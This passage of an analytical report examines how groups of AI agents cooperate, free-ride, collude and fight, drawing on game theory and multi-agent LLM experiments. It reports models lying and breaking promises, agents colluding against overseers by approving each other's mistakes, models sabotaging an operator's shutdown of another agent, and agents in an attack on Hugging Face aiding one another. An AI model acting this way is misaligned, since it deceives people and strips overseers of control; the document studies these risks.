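This intervention added a small amount of authority to groups that had become unequal without it. The rule could override what agents would have done next, but no agent ranked permanently above the others. This central rule made contributions more equal, so reducing unequal influence can require more central control.

### What one generation can show about selection

None of these runs tested the competition that Shulman or Ely and Szentes describe. Natural selection needs differences between agents, copies that inherit those differences, and a process that makes some types more common than others. Venkatesh and Cui gave each agent the same model, ran each group for 20 steps and kept no memory from one run to the next. An agent that gained influence could not use it to get more computing time, make copies of itself or keep its position for the next task.

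Such experiments can still measure how well different arrangements perform, which selection would act on. The hierarchy solved 53 per cent of the tasks and the fully connected group 48 per cent, and the hierarchy also did better with the other three models. If an operator started with equal numbers of both kinds of group and copied them in proportion to these success rates, hierarchies would make up about 73 per cent of the groups after 10 rounds. If hierarchies started as one group in a hundred, they would need about 47 rounds to become the majority.

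This calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same in every round and that both arrangements cost the same to run. The comparisons by Kim and colleagues cast doubt on the first assumption, because the best structure changed with the task. If an operator's work alternated between tasks that favoured different structures, perhaps neither would take over.

Even if hierarchies spread in this way, the operator would have selected them. To find out whether agents form hierarchies of their own accord, researchers would have to let them choose whom to follow, carry those choices into later tasks, and use what they earn to make copies of themselves. Researchers would also need to record whether agents obey instructions they disagree with, because a group could become more unequal over many generations without any agent gaining the authority to command others.

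## Can artificial agents keep cooperating with nobody in charge?

Agents can cooperate without a superior if they expect to deal with each other again, can see what the others did, and have some way to penalize cheating. Language-model agents easily settle on a common convention when none of them gains by departing from it. When agents can gain by cheating, they often use up a shared resource or leave the work to a few. Game theory explains much of this, and studies of human communities suggest remedies. The experiments on artificial agents are simulations, most with only five to eight agents per group.

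### Why free-riding pays

Suppose four agents each have 20 units of compute and can give any number of them to a shared fund, for example to test a tool they all use. The fund multiplies what it receives by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the four. Each unit given produces 1.6 units for the group, but the giver gets back only 0.4.

| Agents that give all 20 units | Each giver ends with | Each of the others ends with |
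|---|---|---|
| Four | 32 | – |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| One | 8 | 28 |
| None | – | 20 |

An agent ends up 12 units better off by giving nothing, whatever the others do. But if all four reason this way, each ends with 20 units instead of 32. Free-riding is economists' term for benefiting from a common good without contributing to it. The temptation to free-ride arises whenever the multiplier is more than 1 but less than the number of agents. It disappears if the agents truly share a goal, because 1.6 units for the group are then worth more to each agent than the one unit it could keep.

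### When the future is worth more than cheating

The prisoner's dilemma poses the same problem for two agents. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect (refuse to cooperate). If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

If the agents meet repeatedly, each can cooperate until the other defects, and defect from then on. Let δ be how much the next round counts relative to the present one. Permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ), while defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation therefore pays if

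3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The future has to count for at least half as much as the present. The four agents with the shared fund happen to have the same threshold, since (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) is also 0.5.

Cooperation in a repeated game depends on the agents not knowing which round is the last, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoopEval*. If two agents knew that the tenth round was the last, each could defect in it without losing anything later. Neither would then have a reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

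Agents must also be able to see whether others cooperate. If an agent notices a defection only with probability *q*, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + *q*), which is 0.67 if it notices half of all defections and 0.8 if it notices a quarter. Large groups also have more accidental lapses. If each agent fails to contribute by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, a group of four gets through 96 per cent of rounds without a lapse, but a group of 100 gets through only 37 per cent. If any lapse ended cooperation, a large group would soon stop cooperating, so it needs milder penalties aimed at the agent responsible.

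### Agents that can change their names

Such penalties work only if the agent responsible keeps its identity. An agent that can return under a new name could take 5 from one partner, disappear, and take 5 from the next. People sometimes do this too, but an operator could do it with thousands of agents at once.

Charging a fee for new names would help. A cheat that starts again under a new name gains 2 now and pays the fee in the next round, so the fee must be at least 2/δ to deter this, or about 2.2 if δ is 0.9. Honest newcomers would also have to pay it.

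It is also unclear whether a copy should inherit the original's record. If it does, one dishonest copy could ruin the reputation of thousands of honest ones. Otherwise, an operator could escape a bad record by making a copy. Attaching records to operators would avoid both problems, but only if others could verify who runs each agent.

Tewolde and colleagues compared ways of sustaining cooperation among six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without these mechanisms, the models consistently defected in single rounds. Repeating the games led to cooperation, but much less when partners varied. Contracts and mediators worked best among capable models.

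A mediator is a third party that agents can let decide for them, and its full plan is public in advance. Suppose it cooperates on behalf of both agents if both use it, and defects on behalf of an agent that uses it alone. With the payoffs above, neither agent can do worse by using the mediator than by refusing. If its partner uses the mediator, an agent gets 3 by using it too and at most 1 by refusing. If its partner doesn't, the agent does as well by using the mediator as by defecting on its own.

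A contract could instead require an agent that defects against a cooperating partner to pay that partner 3. The defector then keeps only 2, less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. Both methods can work between strangers who meet only once, so they suit agents without lasting identities. Nobody commands the agents, since they remain free to refuse, but they depend on a trusted enforcer to carry out the mediator's plan or collect the payment.

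Tewolde and colleagues also simulated competition in which more successful models became more common. Cooperation increased under these mechanisms, which suggests that selection need not favour free-riders if the rules reward cooperation.

### Ostrom's principles for a commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully over long periods. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share. The examples in the second column apply these principles to agents that share a pool of compute.

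| Principle | Example among agents | Does it need an enforcer? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | A list of agents with access | Yes, to keep others out |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits that follow the current supply | No |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | A vote on the limits | No |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Usage records that every agent can read | No, though someone has to watch |
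| Penalties that grow with repeated or serious offences | A warning, then a smaller allowance | Yes |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A quick ruling by an agent with no stake | Only if the loser ignores the ruling |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | The operator leaves the agreed limits alone | No, but those in power must hold back |
| Several layers of organisation for large systems | Small groups manage their own shares of a larger pool | Yes, for limits between groups |

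Ostrom's principles describe communities that have enforcement but no ruler, since an enforcer does not have to be a superior. Farmers who take turns drawing water from a canal have a reason to watch the person before them, and a community can appoint a guard whom it can also dismiss.

Ostrom's findings may not carry over fully to artificial agents. The farmers and fishers she studied usually lived near one another for years and could not easily leave or change their names. Artificial agents can keep far better records of one another's conduct, but may have less to lose from a bad record.

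### Conventions that enforce themselves

Some rules need no enforcement. If everybody else drives on the left, nobody gains by driving on the right. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether language models can reach such conventions without a central authority (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025).

In the main experiment, 24 agents ran on the same model. The program repeatedly paired two of them at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent remembered only its last five pairings, and its instructions did not mention a larger group.

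Populations of each of the four models tested settled on a single letter, three of them by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. In a version with two letters, agents almost always kept a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. A letter that became slightly more common therefore produced more matches, and more agents adopted it.

The group could develop a preference that its members did not have at first. Agents with no memory chose the two letters about equally often, but their populations settled on one letter more often than the other. The preference developed as the agents built up different memories.

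Conventions also differed in how many agents it took to overturn them. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2 per cent (one agent in a population of 48) and 67 per cent of the population to win over the rest. With another model, Llama 3.1, populations that had settled on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any such agents.

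This experiment shows that language models can coordinate without a leader. But no agent in it could gain by breaking the convention, so it gives little evidence that the models would restrain themselves when they could benefit from taking more.

### Shared lakes, rivers and orchards

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, used a simulation called GovSim to test whether agents show restraint. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, so each agent can safely take 10 tonnes a month. If each takes 12, the stock falls from 100 tonnes to 80 and then to 40, which is less than the 60 tonnes they would need for the third month's catch. The other scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, use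 the same arithmetic.

The best of 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs, and most of the others never did. Adding a newcomer told to pursue only its own profit lowered GPT-4o's rate to 33.3 per cent. Poor foresight explains some of the failures. When the researchers reminded agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, the resource lasted four months longer on average.

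Discussion also helped, as agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22 per cent compared with those that could. But talk is less useful if agents break their promises, and *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models readily break public promises out of self-interest. In groups of five, models also told lies that hurt both themselves and the group, at average rates between 3 and 14 per cent.

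GovSim's original models are long out of date. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol. Each team had five agents running the same model and played five trials in the same simulated world. They couldn't talk, but they could see other agents nearby and carry notes from one trial to the next. In one game, apples grew only if agents cleaned a river, which earned the cleaner nothing directly. In the other, apples grew back only if agents left some uneaten nearby.

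To measure how widely agents shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculated an effective number of cleaners:

1/Σᵢ *s*ᵢ²

where *s*ᵢ is agent *i*'s share of the work. If five agents do equal amounts, the result is 5. If one does 60 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, it is 2.5. The number fell over the trials for nearly every model. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

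A team may do well if some members specialise in cleaning, so a fall in the number of members who clean does not always mean free-riding. Teams running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept both total cleaning and earnings high. Free-riding is the better explanation for teams running on GPT-6-Sol and three other models, because both total cleaning and earnings fell in later trials.

In the orchard game, every team ate all the apples before a trial was due to end. Claude Opus 5.5 teams made the apples last much longer than other teams did, but from the third trial on, most of their agents concluded that saving apples was not worthwhile because the other agents would eat them. All five agents on a team ran on the same model, so identical weights were not enough to keep them holding back.

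Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. The Claude agent kept cleaning the river while two others almost stopped, so the team still had apples, but Claude earned much less than in an all-Claude team. In the orchard, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the team used them up as quickly as teams made up of a single weaker model. One agent can keep the river clean for everyone, but in the orchard the other four can take any apples it leaves.

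These results come from three sampled worlds per game. The agents also had no way to agree on limits or punish anyone, so they lacked most of what Ostrom found in lasting communities.

### Does better reasoning lead to free-riding?

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a public-goods game much like the shared fund. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each, they received 20 tokens, joined a group with or without rewards and punishments, and decided how much to give to that group's fund, which multiplied contributions by 1.6. The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These are five of the nine versions they tested:

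| Model | Type | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

People in an earlier experiment of the same design gave an average of 18.3. The o1-mini agents often wrote that giving nothing would maximise their own payoff, which is correct for a single round without punishment. But medium-effort o3-mini never gave so little, so not all the reasoning models free-rode. The result for o1-preview comes from one run. The program gave agents new labels every round, so they could not build individual reputations.

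Later results make reasoning a less convincing explanation. In Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games, recent models defected whether or not they used reasoning. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's two newest small models between 1.5 and 6.3 per cent. How a company trains its models may therefore matter more than how well they reason, although the models compared here also differ in size. Differences in games and instructions may explain why some models cooperated often in this study but not in Tewolde and colleagues' tests.

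Showing agents more of the past doesn't reliably help them cooperate. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it could see one past round, but 25 per cent when it could see 80. The larger GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in that game when it could see at least one past round, but in another game its cooperation rate fell from 91 per cent with two visible rounds to 2 per cent with 80. In repeated-game theory, cooperation depends on agents seeing past conduct, but language models may respond to a long record in ways the theory does not predict.

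### Punishment among equals

In the shared fund, a free-rider gains 12 units. If one unit spent on punishment takes three from the offender, the other agents must spend four units to cancel that gain. All the givers benefit if the offender then contributes, but each would prefer the others to pay for the punishment, which creates a second free-rider problem.

People often punish each other in cooperation games. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites experiments in which this punishment sustained cooperation and people chose to move to groups that allowed it. Language models tend to rely less on punishment. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, people punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. Some models still contributed as much as people did, so punishment was not always necessary.

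When language models do punish, they may choose the wrong targets. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens but slightly reduced the models' contributions. Models that gave more received more punishment, so punishment did not deter giving less.

Groups also hesitate to make rules that penalize their own members. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that agents agreed on in discussion with rules that an outside program found by trial and improvement. The program adopted penalties, but the agents were reluctant to.

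### Laws, dictators and elections

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents make binding rules. Five agents shared a version of GovSim's lake, and each needed seven fish a round to stay in the game. They could write laws as short programs, see the effects in a trial run and pass them by majority vote. The simulation then enforced the laws automatically, without any agent in charge.

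When fish were plentiful, the share of communities that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5 per cent without laws to 75.0 per cent with them. The gain was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons (p = 0.211). In the harshest version, the lake could eventually supply only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents but not five. There, laws raised the share only from 0 to 2.5 per cent.

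The agents often proposed removing a member but rarely agreed to it. In a separate test, voters approved the same law 8 per cent of the time when its preview named the agent it would remove at once, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal would come only in a later crisis. One model approved its own proposals 85 per cent of the time when they would remove another agent, and 3 per cent of the time when they would remove the model itself.

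Rehm also tried letting one agent, a dictator, pass any valid law without a vote. This made hard decisions easier to pass, but only 15.0 per cent of communities lasted without starvation. Giving the community a reserve of 100 units raised the share to 27.5 per cent, mostly without removing anyone, because the spare resources made many of those decisions unnecessary.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested leaders with less power. In groups of eight or twenty agents, candidates proposed policies and the others voted. The winner led the discussion and reported on everyone's catch, but each agent still decided how much to take. Across three models, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 per cent more in total than leaderless groups, and the resource lasted 128.6 per cent longer.

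These are the averages for groups of eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful:

| Leadership | Total catch | Cycles survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected leader | 179 | 4.5 |
| Fixed leader who favoured the group | 221 | 5.8 |
| Fixed leader who wanted to outdo the others | 101 | 1.1 |

A good permanent leader did better than elected ones, and a bad one did worse than no leader at all. Elections helped because voters usually chose candidates who favoured the group. It is less clear how much of the gain over leaderless groups came from voting, because only the elected groups included agents instructed to value others' rewards. Leaders also saw accurate figures for each agent's catch, so they provided the monitoring that Ostrom considered important.

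### Cooperation at other people's expense

Conditions that help agents cooperate can also help them collude, or cooperate at others' expense. Suppose the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma are sellers. Each earns 3 if both keep prices high and 1 if both compete, while a seller that secretly undercuts the other earns 5. They can sustain high prices if δ is at least 0.5. Together they earn 6 instead of 2, and if they sell the same amount at the same cost, their customers pay the extra 4. The pricing programs that Hadfield and Koh describe produced this kind of result without an explicit agreement.

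Making cheating harder to notice can weaken a cartel. If each seller notices only a quarter of the other's secret discounts, δ must be at least 0.8 for the cartel to last. But the same secrecy would make it harder to maintain a commons. A regulator could instead leave conduct visible and penalise collusion from outside. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a proposal in which one program monitors market signals and another gradually increases the penalties. This resembles Ostrom's growing penalties, except that the enforcer protects people outside the group.

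Agents could also collude against their overseer, for example by taking turns approving each other's mistakes. Changing reviewers and hiding who wrote the work would make such favours harder to return. But agents may protect one another even without agreeing to trade favours. Rehm cites research in which models sabotaged an operator's attempt to shut down another agent.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face also cooperated at an outsider's expense. Experiments that measure only how much a group earns, or how long it survives, would count successful collusion as good cooperation. They would also need to measure the effects on customers, overseers and anyone else outside the group.

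## When would conflict break out under each structure?

Capable agents would usually have a reason to settle their disputes, because fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. Talks can still fail if the two sides disagree about who would win, or if one of them could later gain by breaking the deal. A hierarchy can enforce deals among its lower members, but agents may fight over who is at the top. A cooperative community has no top position to fight over, but it also has nobody who can end a dispute. The evidence comes from models of war between states, mathematical results about programs that read each other's code, and experiments in which language models played simple games.

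### Why fighting is a puzzle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states go to war when both would do better to agree on a split without fighting. He considered many common explanations incomplete. The absence of a world government, for example, explains why nobody stops a war, but not why the two sides failed to reach a deal they both preferred.

Suppose two agents dispute a prize worth 100, such as a block of computing time. If they fight, the first wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each loses 10 whether or not it wins. The first agent can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and the second 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives the first agent between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting.

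More generally, let *p* be the first side's chance of winning, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the two sides' costs as shares of the prize. Both sides prefer a deal if the first side's share lies between

*p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂

The width of this range equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so more destructive weapons leave more room for a deal. The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the prize. Fearon points out that when rivals cannot divide a prize, such as a throne, they can often pay compensation or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

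### When both sides expect to win

Now suppose each agent believes it would win with probability 0.75. Each expects 75 − 10 = 65 from a fight and demands at least that much. The demands add up to 130, so no split of 100 can satisfy both.

The two estimates cannot both be right, and the agents could bring them closer together by sharing what they know. But each agent has a reason to appear stronger than it is, and revealing its plan of attack would help its opponent prepare.

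Fearon's model of a single take-it-or-leave-it demand shows how this can lead to war. Suppose both agents know that the first would win with probability 0.6, but only the second knows its own cost of fighting, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. The second agent will always accept a demand for 60. If the first demands 75, the second will fight whenever its cost is below 15, which happens 37.5 per cent of the time. The first agent knowingly accepts this high risk of war because demanding 75 gets it 65.6 on average, more than any other demand would. Asking the second agent about its cost would not help, because every opponent would claim that fighting costs it little.

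Artificial agents could have better ways to share such information. They might open their records to each other, or give their plans to a third program that reported only the odds. This would help only if neither agent could keep some of its forces out of the records.

Better information would not prevent every war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that Britain entered the Second World War as its leaders grew more certain that no acceptable concession would satisfy Hitler. In the standard models of private information, two sides that fully understood each other would make a deal.

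### Deals that one side would later break

Two sides can agree about the odds and still fight if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and no sheriff can stop them. The prospect of meeting again does not deter them, because the victim of a successful attack cannot retaliate.

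The same thing can happen in the dispute over 100 units if attacking first improves an agent's odds. Suppose the first agent wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks and 0.45 if it has to defend. It will attack unless it gets at least 65, and the second agent will attack unless the first accepts 55 or less, so no split prevents an attack. If the advantage were smaller, with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.55, any split that gives the first agent between 55 and 65 would hold. Fearon doubts that such an advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders put great weight on striking first in July 1914, but even they did not reason that one side would attack whatever they agreed.

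Shifts in power cause a related problem. Suppose a data centre is worth 100 a round and each round counts 90 per cent as much as the one before, so permanent control is worth 1,000. An agent that goes to war loses 200, and the winner gains permanent control. One agent has an even chance of winning now but only a 40 per cent chance from the next round on, because its rival is growing.

If the agent attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 200 = 300. If it waits, the most its rival can give it this round is the whole output, worth 100. After that, the rival only has to offer what the agent could expect from a later war, which is 0.4 × 1,000 − 200 = 200, or 180 at today's value. Waiting is therefore worth 100 + 180 = 280, so the agent attacks. It attacks because it expects worse peace terms later, even if it doesn't fear being attacked.

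A slower shift in power could preserve the peace. If the agent's chance of winning fell to 45 per cent in the next round and 40 per cent in the one after, waiting would be worth 100 + 0.9 × 250 = 325. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power connect several causes of war that Fearon treated separately, including the advantage of striking first. Agents that can copy themselves might cause unusually rapid shifts, because a group could double in size as soon as it obtained the hardware.

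A concession can also shift power toward the side that receives it. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. Fearon finds that this mechanism leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession sharply changes the odds of winning. Among agents, that is more likely with the only key to a power station, which can't be divided, than with computing power, which they could hand over a few chips at a time.

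Powell sees disputes over indivisible prizes as problems of trust too. Two claimants to a throne could avoid the damage of a war by drawing lots with the same odds, but the loser might fight anyway.

### Programs that read each other's code

Capable agents might solve the problem of trust by making promises they cannot break. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied players who each submit a computer program to act for them, where each program can read the other's code before it acts. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

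Both programs then cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3, while a player that changed its program would face a defector and get at most 1. Economists call such a pair a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it would get if all the others tried to hold it down. If fighting is the worst the two agents can do to each other, any split that gives the first agent between 50 and 70 meets this condition. A rising agent could also commit to later concessions if its program controlled its actions in every later round.

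Requiring identical code makes the arrangement fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even adding a comment to one program, which doesn't change what it does, would lead the other to defect.

A program could instead look for a mathematical proof of how the other will behave. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) analysed two such designs in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. The cautious design defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, while the trusting design cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. If the programs can search long enough, two cautious programs cooperate and two trusting ones defect, the opposite of what most people would expect.

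Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains why two cautious programs cooperate and two trusting programs defect. Under the theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement. A proof that the cautious programs cooperate would cause them to cooperate, so such a proof exists, and they find it. In the same way, a proof that the trusting programs defect would cause them to defect, so they find that proof. Designers of real agents could mistakenly choose the trusting design because it looks friendlier.

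The limit on proof length also matters. A trusting program that considers only proofs of up to ten characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because proving that its opponent defects takes more than ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

Programs can also simulate each other. To keep two programs from doing this endlessly, each can cooperate without running a simulation in, say, 10 per cent of cases. This works for two players, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains why it fails with three. Each simulated program may simulate two others, so each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average. The tenth level would have about 357 simulations, and the number would keep growing.

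### How well language models read code

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can predict what such programs will do. The researchers showed the models 239 programs written to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names and 84.2 per cent when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Newer models may do better, but an error rate of one in eight would be too high if a mistake could start a war.

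In a second experiment, agents running on Kimi K2 wrote their own programs and revised them after seeing their opponent's previous code. Only the agents told to deceive often used feints, meaning code that seemed mainly intended to mislead the reader, and these agents did not do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated competition between types of agent, either the cooperative type or the deceptive type could take over in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a game about collecting coins, agents told only to maximise their own score displaced both. Letting agents read each other's code therefore does not guarantee that cooperative agents will prevail.

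Real agents will often know less about each other than these programs did. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. They consider this a danger where agents are supposed to check one another, because cooperation between a worker and its inspector would be collusion. An overseer may therefore have to choose between reducing the risk of conflict and reducing the risk of collusion.

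### Proving which code is running

All these results assume that the code an agent discloses is the code that determines its behaviour. In Tennenholtz's setting, the players submit their programs to a shared computer, which runs them. Without such a computer, an agent could disclose a peaceful program and run a different one, or run the disclosed program at first and replace it later.

Special hardware could help, because a chip can sign a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, which others can compare with the disclosed code. They would have to trust the chip's maker, and they could learn nothing from the signature about other machines the agent controlled. Inspectors could count the agent's known chips but could not be sure there were no others.

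Confirming that an agent's neural network has the right weights still does not show what the agent would do in a crisis. Two sides could avoid part of this problem by jointly writing a short, simple program that carries out their deal and running it on a computer that both guard. The program would also need control of the disputed resource, since otherwise either agent could ignore the program. Sharing such a program is a much smaller step than merging their goals, and they could limit it to one dispute.

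### Fights over the top of a hierarchy

A shared superior is a more familiar solution. Fearon notes that a central government makes organised violence dangerous for its citizens because it can punish anyone who uses force. A superior of artificial agents could do more than most governments. For example, it could read both sides' records or pause both sides while it decides.

| Source of conflict | In a hierarchy | In a cooperative community |
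|---|---|---|
| The sides disagree about who would win | A superior can inspect both | Each has to convince the other, or a mediator that both accept |
| One side could later gain by breaking the deal | A superior enforces the deal, unless it is about the top post | The deal has to remain worthwhile for both, or other members have to punish a breach |
| Attacking first brings an advantage | A superior can keep subordinates from having the means to attack | Members can agree to inspections but cannot order them |
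| The sides cannot divide the prize | The top post is such a prize | There is no such prize unless one resource gives control over the rest |

The superior's power to enforce deals makes its own post valuable. Suppose two agents want the top post, which controls resources worth 100, and the first would win a fight with probability 0.6. They could agree that the first takes the post and gives the second 40. But once in charge, the first agent could take the 40 back, and it would have no superior to enforce the deal. If the second agent foresees this, it will treat the promise as worthless and prefer to fight, which gives it an expected 30.

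Powell describes a similar problem within countries, where factions may fight because they cannot commit to sharing the country's resources. Such wars can last a long time. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, compared with 6 of 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985. The periods differ, and many civil wars are fought over regional independence, so these figures are only indirect evidence about fights for the top position in a hierarchy.

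The top post could be less worth fighting for if its holder served a short term or needed other agents' agreement to move resources. Both limits work only if somebody can enforce them against the holder. Copies of an agent that truly shared a goal would gain nothing by replacing one another, although they could still disagree about whose plan was better. If an operator can remove the top agent at any time, agents compete for influence over the operator instead.

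Subordinates can also disobey without wanting the top post. A superior that orders ten agents to cut off an eleventh depends on the ten to do it. The threat of being shut down may not stop them from refusing. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that some agents in the Hugging Face attack ended their own runs to get information for others. Agents like these would be hard to control by threatening each one separately.

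Two hierarchies with no common superior can come into conflict for the same reasons as Fearon's states, even if each is peaceful internally. Those at the top of a strict hierarchy can also order all its members into the same war.

### Disputes with no final arbiter

In a cooperative community, any two members might have to settle a dispute without a superior. Suppose each of the 4,950 pairs in a community of 100 agents has one chance in 10,000 of fighting in a given year. The chance of at least one fight is then about 39 per cent. If the same agents formed two hierarchies of 50, there would be only one pair of rivals, but a war between them could involve everyone. If a war involving everyone had a 1 per cent chance of breaking out each year, an average of about one agent a year would be drawn into fighting under either structure. The community would recover more easily from its fights, unless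 alliances drew in the other members.

Other members can discourage an attack by threatening sanctions, but they can also make a dispute worse by watching it. Fearon observes that a state may fight a war it expects to lose so that others will see how hard it is to subdue. In a community of 100, an agent that gave way to one rival might face the same demand from the other 98. Public records, which help members identify cheats, would make a reputation for resisting such demands more valuable. Two members might therefore compromise more easily if they could keep the terms private.

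*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes conflict from two other ways groups of agents can fail. One is miscoordination, when agents want the same thing but fail to act together. The other is collusion, and the paper's example is pricing programs in the German retail petrol market.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors. Two of them, unequal information and problems of commitment and trust, closely match Fearon's explanations. Others, such as network effects and destabilising dynamics, cover cases that Fearon's model leaves out because he assumes that somebody decides to fight. Automated systems can react to one another in ways their designers did not expect, and Critch and colleagues give the stock market "flash crash" of 2010 as an example. Agents that automatically answered each intrusion with a stronger one could likewise start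 a fight that none of them had planned. A superior able to pause every agent could stop the fight quickly, while members of a community would each have to stop and trust the others to do the same.

### Striking first at an unknown rival

The dark-forest argument claims that some rivals should attack each other as soon as they meet. It is named after a novel by Liu Cixin in which the universe is like a forest full of silent hunters. A civilisation that discovers another cannot be sure of its intentions. Even if the other is weak and peaceful now, it might become strong and hostile before a message could travel there and back. So destroying it at once seems safest, and staying hidden seems wise for everyone.

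Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that if the universe really is a dark forest, an alien artificial superintelligence would be a further threat to humanity's existence. He also warns that such speculation may be "at best distracting and at worst irresponsible", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Luciano Floridi.

The argument combines an extreme advantage of striking first with the fear of a rapid shift in power, either of which can cause war in Fearon's model. Its weakness is that it assumes a first strike will work. If a rival has copies of itself at ten sites and an attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 35 per cent. The attacker would probably leave a survivor with good reason to retaliate. At interstellar distances, where central control is also difficult, the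 attacker would be relying on information about the rival that was years old.

An attack could also reveal the attacker's position to other agents. If many of them are ready to attack, as the argument assumes, this is a serious risk that might outweigh the danger from one quiet neighbour. Uncertainty about a rival's intentions also does not imply that the rival is likely to be hostile.

The argument applies even less well to agents on Earth. They can exchange messages in a fraction of a second, learn about each other before a crisis and call on third parties. The argument would apply best to agents that hid from one another and could destroy each other in a single attack. Making agents easier to identify and harder to destroy would remove much of the reason to strike first.

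### Would a lasting peace make errors permanent?

A single hierarchy could prevent war by leaving no rival able to start one. But if it were wrong about something important, there would be no rival to overthrow it or to show that another way worked better. Whether its errors would be permanent depends on what it was wrong about.

The agent at the top would have a reason to correct its factual errors, because they would hinder its own goal. If it wanted to grow as much food as possible and misjudged the best crop, it would benefit from running trials and listening to subordinates who disagreed. It might still miss an error that all its copies shared, or punish subordinates who reported errors.

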